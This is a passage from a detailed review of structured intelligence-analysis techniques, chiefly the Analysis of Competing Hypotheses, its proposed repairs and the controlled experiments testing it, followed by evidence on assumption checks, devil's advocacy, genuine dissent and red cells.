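The matrix also leaves an audit trail, and Heuer notes that people who disagree can use it to find exactly where they differ. Two managers who argue about the form in general terms may discover that they agree on eleven of the twelve cells and differ only on how surprising E4 is, which a colleague can check in an afternoon. This benefit doesn't depend on the score, so an agency could keep the matrix and stop adding up the minuses.

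### The proposed repairs

The smallest change is to weight the rows. Heuer suggested extra scales for how important each item is and how easily someone could fake it, and a widely used ACH program from the Palo Alto Research Center asks for ratings of credibility and relevance. Weighting requires two more judgments per item and helps when sources vary in quality, but the score still leaves out supporting evidence. In the signup matrix, the form and the price cut have negative ratings only on E4, at −2 and −1, so any positive weight on that row makes the form's penalty double the price cut's. A weight of zero would tie them, and no weight would put the form ahead.

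The second repair is the one shown above, which puts a likelihood in every cell and gives each hypothesis an explicit prior. It corrects the loss of supporting evidence, settles what "consistent" means, and includes priors. But the analyst must supply many numbers. The signup case needs twelve likelihoods and three priors, and a matrix of forty items and five hypotheses needs 200 likelihoods. Accounting for dependence between items takes far more. The signup team would need fifteen numbers for each hypothesis instead of four, or forty-five in all, to describe every way its four yes-or-no items could depend on one another. In practice analysts assume independence, or merge overlapping items by hand, which again relies on judgment.

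Analysts may also feel that 0.4 is more precise than their judgment. Pope and Jøsang address this with subjective logic, a calculus in which the analyst divides each opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. To get a single probability, the method multiplies the uncertainty by the base rate, which serves as a prior, and adds the result to the belief. With belief 0.7, disbelief 0.1, uncertainty 0.2 and a base rate of 0.5, the probability is 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8. The method also uses the analyst's other answers to calculate how diagnostic each item of evidence is, so nobody has to judge that separately.

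Pope and Jøsang's method requires many judgments from the analyst, as well as a base rate for each hypothesis and each item of evidence. The analyst must decide whether each item is causal, meaning that it helps bring the hypothesis about, or derivative, meaning that it is a sign of the hypothesis. For a derivative item such as krypton, the analyst estimates how probable the item is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. For a causal item, the analyst estimates how probable the hypothesis is if the item is true and if it is false.

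Their example of a causal item is President Kennedy's public warning in 1962 against Soviet missiles in Cuba. An analyst who asks how probable the warning would be if missiles were on their way may take it as a sign of missiles, even though Kennedy meant it to deter them. The calculations are too laborious to do by hand, so the method needs software, and a reader who can't follow the calculus has to trust the result. *An evidential model for the analysis of competing hypotheses* describes a related approach that uses belief functions to represent uncertainty about the weight of evidence for or against a hypothesis and automates part of the procedure.

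Pope and Jøsang's advice on priors is more debatable. For events that happen only once, they recommend giving every hypothesis the same prior and strongly discourage anything else. They want analysts to enter any reason for favouring a hypothesis as evidence, where others can see it and nobody will count it twice. This is more transparent, and it would stop analysts from building their first impressions into the prior. But the priors then depend on how the team divides up the hypotheses. If a team with three hypotheses splits "faulty form" into "fault on phones" and "fault on all devices", the combined prior for a faulty form rises from a third to a half.

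Niemoczynski proposes dropping disconfirmation altogether. In an Abductive Hypothesis Matrix, the analyst rates how well each hypothesis explains each item of evidence, from 1 (very weak) to 5 (very strong), and picks the hypothesis with the highest total. In his hypothetical example, the analyst must judge whether India is testing nuclear weapons, given ambiguous seismic signals, building work at test sites, reports of covert activity and no radioactive traces. Concealed testing scores 20 points, natural earthquakes 15 and no testing 11. His version of ACH picks earthquakes instead, because only two items count against that hypothesis and three count against each of the others.

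This takes the analyst little more work than ACH, and it brings supporting evidence back into the score. Adding 3 to each rating in the signup matrix converts it to the same 1-to-5 scale. The totals are then 16 for the form, 11 for the price cut and 10 for the season, the same order that Bayes' rule gives with equal priors. The method still leaves out priors. Niemoczynski also wants analysts to rate each item in light of all the others, so the building work counts twice, once by raising the rating of the seismic signals and once in its own row. A hypothesis that includes concealment will fit almost any missing evidence, so a score based on fit alone will tend to favour it.

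van Gelder (2009) changes the layout and not the arithmetic. In hypothesis mapping, the analyst draws boxes and arrows that link the main question to hypotheses, evidence and the arguments beneath them. Van Gelder presents this as an alternative to ACH with complementary strengths, and says that an analyst might use both on one problem. A map can show things that a table cell can't. The matrix records a −2 for the form on E4 and hides the premise that this rating depends on, the single-cause assumption from the key assumptions check. On a map the premise would have a box of its own, with the evidence for and against it underneath.

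Hypothesis mapping takes training. Van Gelder stresses that people can do it badly, that doing it rigorously requires a grasp of such co-premises, and that it works best with dedicated software. He says the method promises a better hit rate but cites no test. A map also doesn't show how to combine its arguments into a probability. Johansson, in *Argument Mapping in Intelligence Analysis*, finds it unclear what part ACH or Bayesian analysis should play in the argument maps that the intelligence literature describes, so an analyst who wants both the structure and the numbers has to work out how to join them.

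## Controlled experiments with people on ACH

ACH could help people even with a faulty scoring rule, since filling in the matrix might make an analyst think harder and judge better, even if they ignore the total. To find out, researchers give two groups the same problem, tell only one to use ACH, and compare the results. If the researchers assign people to the groups at random, a large difference probably comes from the method.

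The first such experiment was a small one by Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, which compared a hypothesis matrix with less formal analysis. The Joint Military Intelligence College published the results in January 2000. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reports that the matrix helped analysts find the right answer to one problem but not to another, and that both problems had fewer than twenty items of evidence. The Federation of American Scientists (2006) overstated these results when it recommended Folker's paper, describing a significant advantage for the matrix.

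### The battleship experiment

Most research on confirmation bias had used puzzles with fewer than ten pieces of information. Cheikes and colleagues at the MITRE Corporation, a research organisation that serves the US government, wanted a task closer to a real investigation. They chose the April 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa. Nobody has established its cause for certain, but there were three explanations: a crewman rammed the powder bags in too hard, static electricity set off the powder, or the gun captain planted a device.

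Twenty-four employees of a large research company volunteered, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. Twelve, picked at random, took a short ACH tutorial and filled in a matrix as they read. The other twelve only read, then filled in the same matrix at the end so that the researchers could compare ratings. Everyone received sixty items of evidence in four rounds of fifteen and divided 100 points among the three explanations after each round. The first thirty items contained nothing against any explanation and favoured the rammed powder and the planted device. By the end, static electricity had the least evidence against it, by the researchers' own ratings. Someone who anchored on the first round would therefore be expected to stay with one of the other two explanations.

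Both groups ended up ranking the rammed powder first. The ACH users' average for static electricity rose from 23 points to 32, while the other group's fell from 30 to 29. But individual changes ranged from a loss of 42 points to a gain of 40, so with twelve people in each group, a difference of that size could easily be chance. Participants may also have had good reason to rate the evidence differently from the researchers, in which case staying with the first explanation was not an error.

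To measure confirmation bias, the researchers correlated each person's confidence in an explanation with that person's ratings of the next fifteen items. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero would mean that earlier beliefs had no effect on how people read later evidence. The correlation was .36 without ACH and .28 with it, a difference that chance could again explain. Participants rated an item as pointing the opposite way from the researchers' rating only 14 times out of a possible 984. The bias appeared in how strong the ratings were. An item that supported a person's favoured explanation might get +2, while a comparable item for a rival got +1 or 0.

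ACH did better with novices. Among people with no analytic experience, the correlation was .77 without ACH and .19 with it. Among analysts it was .18 without ACH and .30 with it, a difference that chance could explain. The novice result is probably the best ACH has had in an experiment, but it comes from only five novices without the method and seven with it. The significance test also counted each person's nine pairs of ratings as separate observations, which makes the result look stronger than a sample of twelve people can support. A 2008 journal article with Paul Lehner as first author reports the same experiment, so it is not additional evidence.

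ACH users' mistakes about neutral evidence were also more balanced, though at least as frequent. When the researchers thought an item had no bearing on an explanation, people without ACH who disagreed usually took it as support (61 out of 78 times). ACH users who disagreed split almost equally between taking it as support and as evidence against the explanation (53 out of 101).

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

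The most detailed trial took place during a training course at a British intelligence organisation. Half of the 50 analysts, picked at random, took a half-day class on ACH and then had to use it on a test problem. The others worked however they liked and took the class afterwards. The analysts were 28 years old on average and had about 14 months' experience. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examines what the analysts wrote on paper, and an earlier paper by Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami examines the probabilities the analysts gave at the end.

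In the problem, four tribes live in an invented region called Zuma. The Acanda make up 5 percent of the population, the Bango 20, the Conda 30 and the Dengo 45. A government has captured a random inhabitant and questioned him under a truth serum, so his answers are accurate. The analyst must say which tribe he belongs to, given twelve facts about him, such as that he is under 40 and uses social media, and the percentage of each tribe that shares each trait. If the traits are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 46 percent for Conda, 31 for Dengo, 15 for Bango and 8 for Acanda.

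| | ACH | No set technique | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | .26 | .21 | no |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 | no |
| Correlation with the correct order of the tribes | .29 | .24 | no |
| Named the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 | no |
| Correlation of usefulness ratings with the benchmark | .68 | .17 | yes |
| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 | yes |
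| Final answer matched own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 | yes |

ACH made no statistically significant difference to accuracy, as measured by the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between the analyst's probability for each tribe and the correct one. The average error was slightly higher with ACH. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from ACH lowering the error by .02 to raising it by .11, so more than a tiny benefit on this task would be surprising.

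The one clear benefit of ACH was that its users were far better at judging which evidence was useful. After the analysis, everyone rated how useful each of the twelve traits had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with how much knowing each trait improves the chance of naming the right tribe. But ACH users didn't turn this knowledge into better probabilities. In the other group, people who rated the traits more accurately also tended to make smaller errors in their probabilities (a correlation of −.42), while among ACH users the correlation was only −.10. Mandel and colleagues suggest that the matrix focuses analysts on one row, or piece of evidence, at a time and then gives them only a crude rule for combining the rows. They hadn't predicted this result and want someone to repeat the test.

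The population shares are the priors in this problem, and ACH doesn't prompt analysts to use them. Dividing each tribe's correct probability by its share of the population shows how well the twelve traits fit that tribe: about 1.6 for Acanda, 1.5 for Conda, 0.75 for Bango and 0.7 for Dengo. The traits fit Acanda and Conda about equally well, so the main reason to choose Conda is that its population is six times as large. Only three of the 25 ACH users took the shares into account, compared with just over half of the other group.

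Most ACH users also left out parts of the method. Only five scored the tribes by inconsistent evidence alone, as their training required. Nineteen added up the evidence on both sides, which is closer to what probability theory recommends. Ten skipped the sensitivity test, and only one person applied the rating scale consistently across all the evidence. Nine reached a conclusion that didn't follow from their own matrix. This weakens the argument that ACH leaves a reliable audit trail, since over a third of the matrices would have misled a reviewer about how the analyst reached the answer.

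Twenty of the 25 people in the comparison group reorganised the information on paper, and sixteen drew a matrix, fourteen of them with hypotheses across the top as in ACH. The trial therefore compared ACH with the habits of analysts who often draw a table anyway. One other difference did favour ACH, with 23 of its users identifying all twelve relevant facts, against 17 in the comparison group.

### Repairing the numbers afterwards

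Both groups gave probabilities that added up to far more than one, which can't be right when the man belongs to exactly one tribe. Mandel and colleagues later changed each analyst's four numbers as little as possible to make them sum to one. For example, .2, .3, .4 and .3, which total 1.2, become .15, .25, .35 and .25. This reduced the average error across both groups by 35 percent, from .23 to .15, with no further input from the analysts. Dividing each number by the total worked slightly better, with an average error of .13. After the correction, the ACH group was about as accurate as the other, because its larger totals had caused much of its extra error.

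The researchers then averaged the repaired answers. With all 50 analysts combined, the error was .09, 61 percent below the original figure. Most of the gain came from the first three analysts. Giving extra weight to people whose original numbers were more coherent did slightly worse than a plain average.

These gains look less impressive because the same methods also improved random numbers. The researchers had a computer generate random probabilities for the four tribes. The repair cut their error from .33 to .21, about the same proportion as for the analysts, and averaging improved them too. Averaging helps because the mean of many random answers that sum to one is about 25 percent for each tribe. That answer has an error of only .135, lower than the typical repaired analyst's. Someone who copied the population shares from the scenario would have had an error of .095, almost as low as that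 of all fifty analysts together, but would have named the wrong tribe.

The error measure therefore rewards cautious estimates as well as knowledge. The ranking of the tribes is better evidence for averaging. As the researchers combined more analysts' answers, the ranking came steadily closer to the correct one, which didn't happen with the random answers. Each analyst apparently knew a little about which tribes were more likely, but their answers were very noisy, and averaging removed some of the noise.

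Averaging requires several people to judge the same question separately, which Mandel and colleagues say agencies rarely arrange. They tested averaging on one problem with one set of correct answers, so the size of the gain could be quite different on other problems.

### Doubtful evidence and the order of evidence

A defender of ACH can fairly object that real evidence doesn't come as exact percentages from a man on truth serum. Karvetski and Mandel designed their experiment partly to meet this objection. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and gave them six invented graffiti cases, each with a suspect who was either a gang member or a street artist. Every case included a background check that called one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and claims from two informants, labelled with NATO's reliability codes. An A1 report is completely credible and comes from a completely reliable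 source, while an F3 report is possibly true and comes from a source whose reliability can't be judged.

Such a case has no agreed right answer, so the researchers compared each participant's judgment with that person's own reading of the evidence. Before the cases began, participants stated the probability they attached to each phrase and code. Suppose someone takes "likely" to mean 75 percent, F3 to mean 55 percent and A1 to mean 95 percent. In one case, the suspect is likely a street artist according to the background check, an F3 informant agrees, and an A1 informant says the suspect is a gang member. The odds of a street artist start at 3 to 1, rise to about 3.7 to 1 after the first informant, and fall to about 1 to 5 after the second. This person's own numbers therefore imply an 84 percent probability that the suspect is a gang member.

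Participants didn't come close to this standard, with or without ACH. The answer they rated more likely matched their own Bayesian answer only 65 percent of the time. Their probabilities were also much too cautious, averaging about 13 percentage points from fifty-fifty when Bayes' rule put them 33 points away. In both groups, the probabilities for the two answers added up to more than one, and about a quarter of final choices didn't match the answer the same person had just rated more probable.

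ACH users were slightly less consistent than the others. The six cases formed three pairs, and the evidence within a pair was identical except that the labels "gang member" and "street artist" were swapped, so a consistent person should give mirror-image probabilities. ACH users missed this by 22 points on average and the others by 18, a difference just short of statistical significance. A report that participants considered no better than a coin toss still moved ACH users' ratings about a third as much as a perfectly reliable one.

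The experiment measured whether people's judgments were consistent with each other, not whether they were right. The ACH users had also learned the method from one slide and the instructions on the form, which is less training than analysts get. But the form took them through each step, so this time they couldn't skip the scoring. An earlier experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin measured accuracy too. Mock analysts gave probabilities before and after using ACH. Their probabilities were less coherent afterwards, and no more accurate than a comparison group's. When the researchers averaged people's answers, the averages from before ACH were more accurate.

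Martha Whitesmith, who studied intelligence analysis at King's College London, tested whether ACH reduces order effects and confirmation bias. She used the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office teaches to British intelligence staff, and adapted the scenario mainly from the US government's 2005 review of the intelligence on Iraqi weapons. Participants started with their belief split evenly between two hypotheses. ACH had no statistically significant effect on the share of participants who showed order effects or confirmation bias, or on how strongly confirmation bias affected their analysis. The possibility of deception had the most influence on how credible participants found the information. Analysts using this version of ACH rate the credibility of each item, but the final score does not include those ratings.

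Whitesmith also reinterpreted the battleship results. In her view, participants gave too much weight to the evidence they saw first, which is an order effect that Cheikes and colleagues mislabelled as confirmation bias. If the order of the evidence is the problem, filling in a matrix as reports arrive may do little to fix it, because the analyst still reads the early reports first.

### Law students and expert witnesses

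Enide Maegherman and colleagues tested ACH with 191 law students, who read that a suspect might be guilty of an offence and then chose which questions to ask next. Some questions could incriminate the suspect further, and others could clear the suspect. One group learned ACH, and the other received information about cognitive bias. Both groups chose more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could confirm guilt, and both considered guilt less likely after seeing the answers. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix, and on average the group rated its helpfulness at 57 out of 100.

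In this experiment ACH had no bias to remove. The students may have been naturally even-handed, or the warning about bias may have been enough for the comparison group, in which case ACH took more work to get the same result. It is unclear which explanation is right, because every group received some help.

Jana Otzipka met the same difficulty in 2025 with 222 law students and an ambiguous homicide. No confirmation bias appeared, but ACH users became significantly more confident in their judgments of guilt, according to *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)* (2026), a page from Product on Purpose's online library, which grades reasoning methods by their evidence. If that holds up, it is worrying, because a method that makes people more confident without making them more accurate could do real damage in a courtroom or a briefing for a minister.

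The newest experiment, reported in Otzipka and Volbert's *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (2026), did find a bias. It studied adversarial allegiance, the tendency of expert witnesses to lean towards the side that hired them. The 159 participants, who already knew something about assessing witnesses, played experts in a child sexual abuse case. According to Product on Purpose, allegiance showed in the evidence participants chose to emphasise, and ACH had no significant effect on that choice or on their ratings of the witness's credibility.

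### The layout of the matrix

Another group, Dhami, Belton and colleagues, tested one component of ACH, the table, in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (2024). They gave 161 staff and students at a British university problems with two hypotheses and twelve items of evidence. The researchers had already marked each item as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. They built one problem so that anyone who counted only supporting evidence would pick hypothesis A, and anyone who also considered contradicting evidence would pick B.

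Some participants saw the standard ACH table, with hypotheses as columns and evidence as rows. A second group saw the table with rows and columns swapped, and a third read paragraphs. Most people who saw the swapped table picked B, while most people in the other two groups picked A. The researchers suggest that giving each hypothesis its own row lets a reader follow its evidence from left to right before moving to the next one. Heuer's standard layout may suit rating evidence but not combining it. This would agree with the trial of 50 analysts, in which ACH users rated the evidence well but combined it badly.

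The second study makes this less certain. Sixty-two Dutch military analysts and officer cadets worked on similar problems in the standard layout. Two-thirds of them weighed evidence on both sides, and 19 percent relied on supporting evidence alone. So the layout that seemed to go with one-sided reading among students did little visible harm to people with military training, though the two studies classified participants slightly differently. Another 15 percent relied only on contradicting evidence, as analysts using ACH are supposed to do. They were the least likely to change their answer when the researchers changed the credibility of the evidence. A third of these nine people did so, compared with 98 percent of those who weighed both sides.

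### Why two reviews disagree

In 2017 Stephen Coulthart reviewed the research on twelve structured techniques and concluded that ACH was effective and had a "highly credible evidence base". In 2024 John Wilcox and David Mandel reviewed seven articles on six experiments and concluded that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve the quality of judgment and may harm it. They said parts of the method might help, but advised agencies to stop requiring analysts to learn or use it.

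Much of the disagreement comes from when the reviews were written. When Coulthart wrote, the published experiments were Folker's, the MITRE one, and a few small studies of ACH software and student groups. The trial with British analysts and nearly all the other evidence on accuracy came later. The reviewers also counted different things as success. The lower correlation between belief and evidence ratings in the battleship experiment supports ACH if the aim is to reduce confirmation bias, but it doesn't show whether analysts get more answers right. Mandel and colleagues had already called Coulthart's verdict unwarranted, since the studies were weak and the MITRE result applied only to people who weren't analysts.

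Mandel isn't neutral either. He has criticised ACH for years and helped run three of the experiments in the review. The other experiments reduce this concern. Whitesmith and Maegherman worked independently of him and found no benefit, and the MITRE team wrote that it had no evidence of a reliable effect on confirmation bias, though it thought the results justified more research on ACH. The later review is more convincing on accuracy and bias. Its suggestion that ACH does harm has weaker support, because most of the differences in that direction could be due to chance.

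### What the experiments could detect

Most of these experiments were too small to detect a modest effect. With 25 people per group, an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much individuals typically vary, and for the height of adult men 0.8 of one is between five and six centimetres. With 12 people per group, as in the battleship experiment, the difference has to be about 1.2 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. In the trial of 50 analysts, the group without ACH was more accurate by 0.43 standard deviations. If that is the true size of the effect, a trial like this would detect it only about one time in three, and an 80 percent chance would require about 85 people per group. The experiment with 227 people could detect effects of about 0.4 standard deviations, so its failure to find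 any benefit counts for more.

The tasks were also artificial. Dhami and colleagues expect that this favored ACH, because a method that can't help with clean numbers and a complete list of hypotheses is unlikely to help with messier problems. This is a good argument about the scoring, but it is weaker for the first two steps, listing the hypotheses and the evidence. Analysts in the tribe problem received both lists ready-made, so the experiment didn't test the part of the method that is supposed to prevent premature convergence. Researchers have barely tested that part. In one study of 27 junior engineers, those who used ACH didn't consistently produce more hypotheses than those who used either of two other techniques, neither of which is mainly for testing hypotheses.

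Most participants were beginners with at most half a day of training in ACH. In a 2007 study by Trent, Voshell and Patterson, army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions, so it is hard to say how well a committed expert would do with it. Arguably, nobody has tested ACH as Heuer meant it, but agencies also teach it in short courses to people who then skip steps, and the experiments are a fair test of ACH as those people use it. The British defence ministry, like the US Army, departs from Heuer's scoring. Its manual has analysts score how likely each item of evidence would be under each hypothesis, add up the points, and choose the hypothesis with the highest total.

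There is little evidence about teams. *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) describes a test of software that let groups share ACH matrices. Groups whose members began with different beliefs showed less confirmation bias than like-minded groups, but they did no better than people working alone. The researchers thought the effort of coordinating had cancelled out the benefit. Everyone used ACH, so the test can't show whether ACH itself helps a team. Pirolli also reports that people who used the software considered no more evidence, and produced no more hypotheses, than people who did ACH by hand.

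All these experiments evaluated the person who filled in the matrix. None tested whether the finished matrix helped a colleague find mistakes, which is the benefit that defenders of ACH as a record have in mind.

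## Experiments on assumption checks, devil's advocacy and red cells

The evidence on the other techniques is much more uneven than the evidence on ACH. Researchers have run group experiments on devil's advocacy since the 1970s, mostly to learn how companies should make strategic decisions. Nobody seems to have published a controlled experiment on red cells that challenge an analysis, or on the key assumptions check, although Artner and colleagues list the key assumptions check among the most common techniques.

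### Near relatives of the key assumptions check

Psychologists have tested several exercises that resemble parts of the assumption check. Belton and Dhami (2020), in *Cognitive biases and debiasing in intelligence analysis*, criticize agencies for largely passing over tested remedies for bias and adopting untested, ad hoc techniques.

The simplest exercise is to write down a reason why you might be wrong. In a 1980 study by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, people answered two-choice general-knowledge questions and said how sure they were. People tend to be overconfident on such questions, and may feel 80 percent sure, for instance, when they are right only 70 percent of the time. Writing down a reason against their chosen answer brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, but writing down a reason for it didn't help, presumably because they had already thought of one. If this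 result carries over to the key assumptions check, asking when a premise might fail does more good than asking why it must be true.

The 2011 National Academies report on intelligence analysis cites a related procedure that the psychologist Hal Arkes used with physicians. The procedure counters hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one knew the outcome all along, by having people explain how the case could have turned out differently.

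Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested "considering the opposite" on students with strong views on capital punishment. The students read two studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Students usually judge the study they agree with to be better done, and come away more convinced than before. Telling them to be fair and objective made no difference. The bias went away when the researchers told students to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite. A specific question therefore seems to work better than a general warning about bias.

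In a premortem, devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down why. In a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, people explained an event more fully if they imagined that it had definitely happened, but the researchers did not check whether the extra reasons were correct. This experiment is the source of the common claim that a premortem makes people 30 percent better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) found that a premortem lowered students' confidence in a plan for handling a flu epidemic more than listing its pros and cons did, which is an improvement only if the students had been overconfident.

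There is also some evidence that imagining alternatives can do harm. Artner and colleagues cite two experiments by Philip Tetlock, who studies expert forecasting, in which developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. The likely reason is that a detailed story makes an outcome feel more probable, so someone who imagines many ways for a government to fall may assign them probabilities that add up to far more than 100 percent. An analyst who lists eight ways an assumption could fail runs the same risk. It seems reasonable to expect a key assumptions check to reduce overconfidence a little, but we don't know whether it helps analysts find the assumption that is wrong.

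### An assigned advocate against no advocate

Research on devil's advocacy compares it with several other ways of reaching a decision. In the expert approach, the decision maker receives one recommended plan and nobody challenges it. In the consensus approach, a group talks until everyone can accept a decision. Dialectical inquiry goes further than devil's advocacy because someone must build a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the group then debates both plans.

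Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) gave groups of MBA students a business case and had judges rate the results. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made better recommendations and surfaced better assumptions than consensus groups, and dialectical inquiry beat devil's advocacy on assumptions. This is probably the closest existing test of whether a set procedure improves a group's assumptions. Consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to keep working together. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison over time with middle managers who did strategic planning, and consensus groups again did worse.

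Researchers long disagreed about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better, and Schwenk (1989) pooled the studies in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* to try to settle the question. Schwenk's second meta-analysis (1990) found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk likewise conclude from the earlier research that both methods beat the expert approach.

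But pooling the studies can't fix a weakness they share. Schweiger et al. point out that much of this work used an artificial task in which people learn to predict a number from several imperfect clues. Devil's advocacy is meant for people with a reputation to protect or a favourite theory to defend, and participants in such a task have neither. Schweiger et al. also found the results equivocal, and saw signs that the order in which people received the material affected the outcome. Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which an advocate did not lead people to re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes left them more confident in the hypothesis they already preferred.

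More conflict isn't always better, either. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) pooled studies of conflict in teams and found that disagreement about the work correlated with worse performance (−.23). A larger meta-analysis by de Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012) found a correlation close to zero. Most of these studies measured how much existing teams argued, so poor results may have caused some of the arguments. De Dreu and Weingart accept that holding different opinions before a discussion seems to improve decisions, but add that the benefit breaks down quickly as conflict grows more intense.

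### Assigned advocates and sincere dissenters

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who has long studied dissent, tested roughly the objection that CIA officials had raised in Colby's day, that everyone knows a devil's advocate is acting a part. She describes the experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Each participant discussed a compensation case with three other people, whose arguments the researchers had scripted. Two of them shared the participant's view that the compensation should be low. In one condition, the third agreed. In the others, the third argued for high compensation, either as their own view or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were word for word the same in both cases. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case.

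People who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for the view they already held, while those who had faced sincere dissent thought more widely. Both speakers used the same script, so the difference must come from what listeners believed about the speaker. A plausible explanation is that a sincere lone dissenter might know something, whereas an advocate would have objected regardless of the truth. A group can answer an advocate's objections, feel that it has duly considered dissent, and become more confident.

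Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, varied what the group knew about the advocate. Some groups knew that the advocate privately held the assigned position, some knew that the advocate held the opposite one, and some didn't know the advocate's view. The researchers measured the quantity and quality of the solutions people came up with. The sincere dissenter was more effective than all three kinds of advocate, even the one who sincerely held the assigned position. The role itself seems to have weakened the message, so appointing an advocate who really disagrees may not be enough.

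Two German experiments used real differences of opinion within the group. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, tested whether 201 employees and managers, in groups of three, sought information that supported the option they favoured. Including members who already disagreed reduced this bias more than using a devil's advocate did.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, gave 135 three-person groups a hiring decision with four candidates. In a hidden profile, the members hold different pieces of information, and the best choice becomes visible only when they pool them. Suppose candidate A has six strengths, split two to each member, and candidate B has four, which all three members know. Each member alone prefers B by four to two, and only the group as a whole could discover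 that A leads by six to four.

Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the right candidate. Groups that disagreed at the start did significantly better, even when no member preferred the right candidate, and better still when one did. It made no difference whether one person disagreed or all three had different favourites. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to more intense discussion and partly to less biased discussion. A dissenter can therefore help even when wrong, because the argument gets people to mention facts they would otherwise have left out.

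These results don't contradict the research in favour of devil's advocacy, since the comparisons are different. An assigned advocate seems to be better than no challenge and worse than a colleague who really disagrees, though the size of either gap for intelligence problems is unknown. Nemeth believes that people can come close to real dissent with enough effort. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she recommends spending several days writing pages about why a decision is wrong, then defending them under questioning. She calls this "a clone of authentic dissent", but the experiments tested only quick role-play.

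### Red cells

"Red teaming" also covers exercises in which people attack a system, for example by trying to break into a computer network or smuggle a dummy weapon past a checkpoint. These exercises produce some evidence, since the attackers either succeed or fail. Behlendorf and Ackerman (2023), in *DESSRT*, note that even this work has rarely been both systematic and large in scale. A successful break-in reveals a weakness in the system, but it is not evidence about whether a separate team improves a judgment about a foreign government's plans, where the right answer may stay unknown for years.

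There is plenty of advice on red cells that challenge an analysis, but almost no data. The University at Albany has collected recommended practices for red teams and rated the support for each. It found that the literature agrees on independence, diversity and involvement from the first stage to the last, without empirical validation. The warning against mirror-imaging is universally accepted but has not been directly tested. The U.S. Army War College's *Maximize Your Returns* argues for trained red-team members in divisions, brigades and battalions, but relies on doctrine, historical examples and interviews.

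One experiment bears on the role-playing part of red cells. Green and Armstrong (2011) asked people to predict the decisions made in nine real conflicts, given a list of possible outcomes. Guessing would have been right 28 percent of the time. Students who thought through each party's role were right 33 percent of the time, and more expert participants 31 percent. When groups of students instead played the parties and acted out the conflict with one another, their decisions matched the real ones 60 percent of the time. Nine conflicts is a small sample, and Armstrong had long promoted this kind of simulation, but the gap is large. It suggests that a red cell that writes memos in a leader's voice may learn little, and might do better to have some members play the leader's rivals and allies and argue back.

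A proper test of a red cell would compare it with a second team of the same size that works on the same question for the same time but is not told to challenge anyone. Otherwise, if a forecast improves after an agency gives the draft to a red cell, the extra hours of work may be the reason.

### What makes a challenge work

Coulthart's 2017 review, which favoured ACH, grew out of a doctoral dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*. It drew on a random sample from more than 2,000 studies and found moderate to strong evidence for three of twelve techniques: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. Coulthart also concluded that conflict tends to improve analysis, that face-to-face collaboration reduces creativity, and that weighing evidence matters more than looking for disconfirming evidence.

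An experiment with 21 graduate students of intelligence studies supported the conclusions about face-to-face work and weighing evidence, but the conclusion about conflict rests on the review alone. A sample that small can detect only a very large effect. The result on face-to-face work is still believable because it agrees with many larger experiments on brainstorming. Five people who list ideas separately produce more distinct ideas in total than five people in one room, partly because people in a room have to take turns talking.

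Independence has the clearest support, and the arithmetic explains why. Suppose two analysts estimate the same quantity, neither leans consistently high or low, and the typical error of each is 10 units. If r is the correlation between their errors, the typical error of their average is

10 × √((1 + r) / 2).

When the errors are unrelated (r = 0), the average of the two analysts' estimates is off by about 7 units. At r = 0.5 it is off by about 8.7, and when both analysts make the same mistakes (r = 1), the second one adds nothing. This fits research on teams by Hollenbeck and colleagues, cited by De Dreu and Weingart, which found that members were more valuable when their recommendations were not correlated. *The CACHE study* (2008), by Convertino, Billman and colleagues, also fits. It appears to report the same test of shared ACH software that Pirolli described, in which the like-minded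 groups were the most biased.

Sincerity comes next. Nemeth's comparisons directly support it, although she measured participants' thoughts and solutions, not the accuracy of their forecasts. Backing a real alternative also helps. The hiring groups did best when someone backed the right candidate, but they also improved when the dissenter was wrong, so a group doesn't need to wait for a dissenter who has the right answer.

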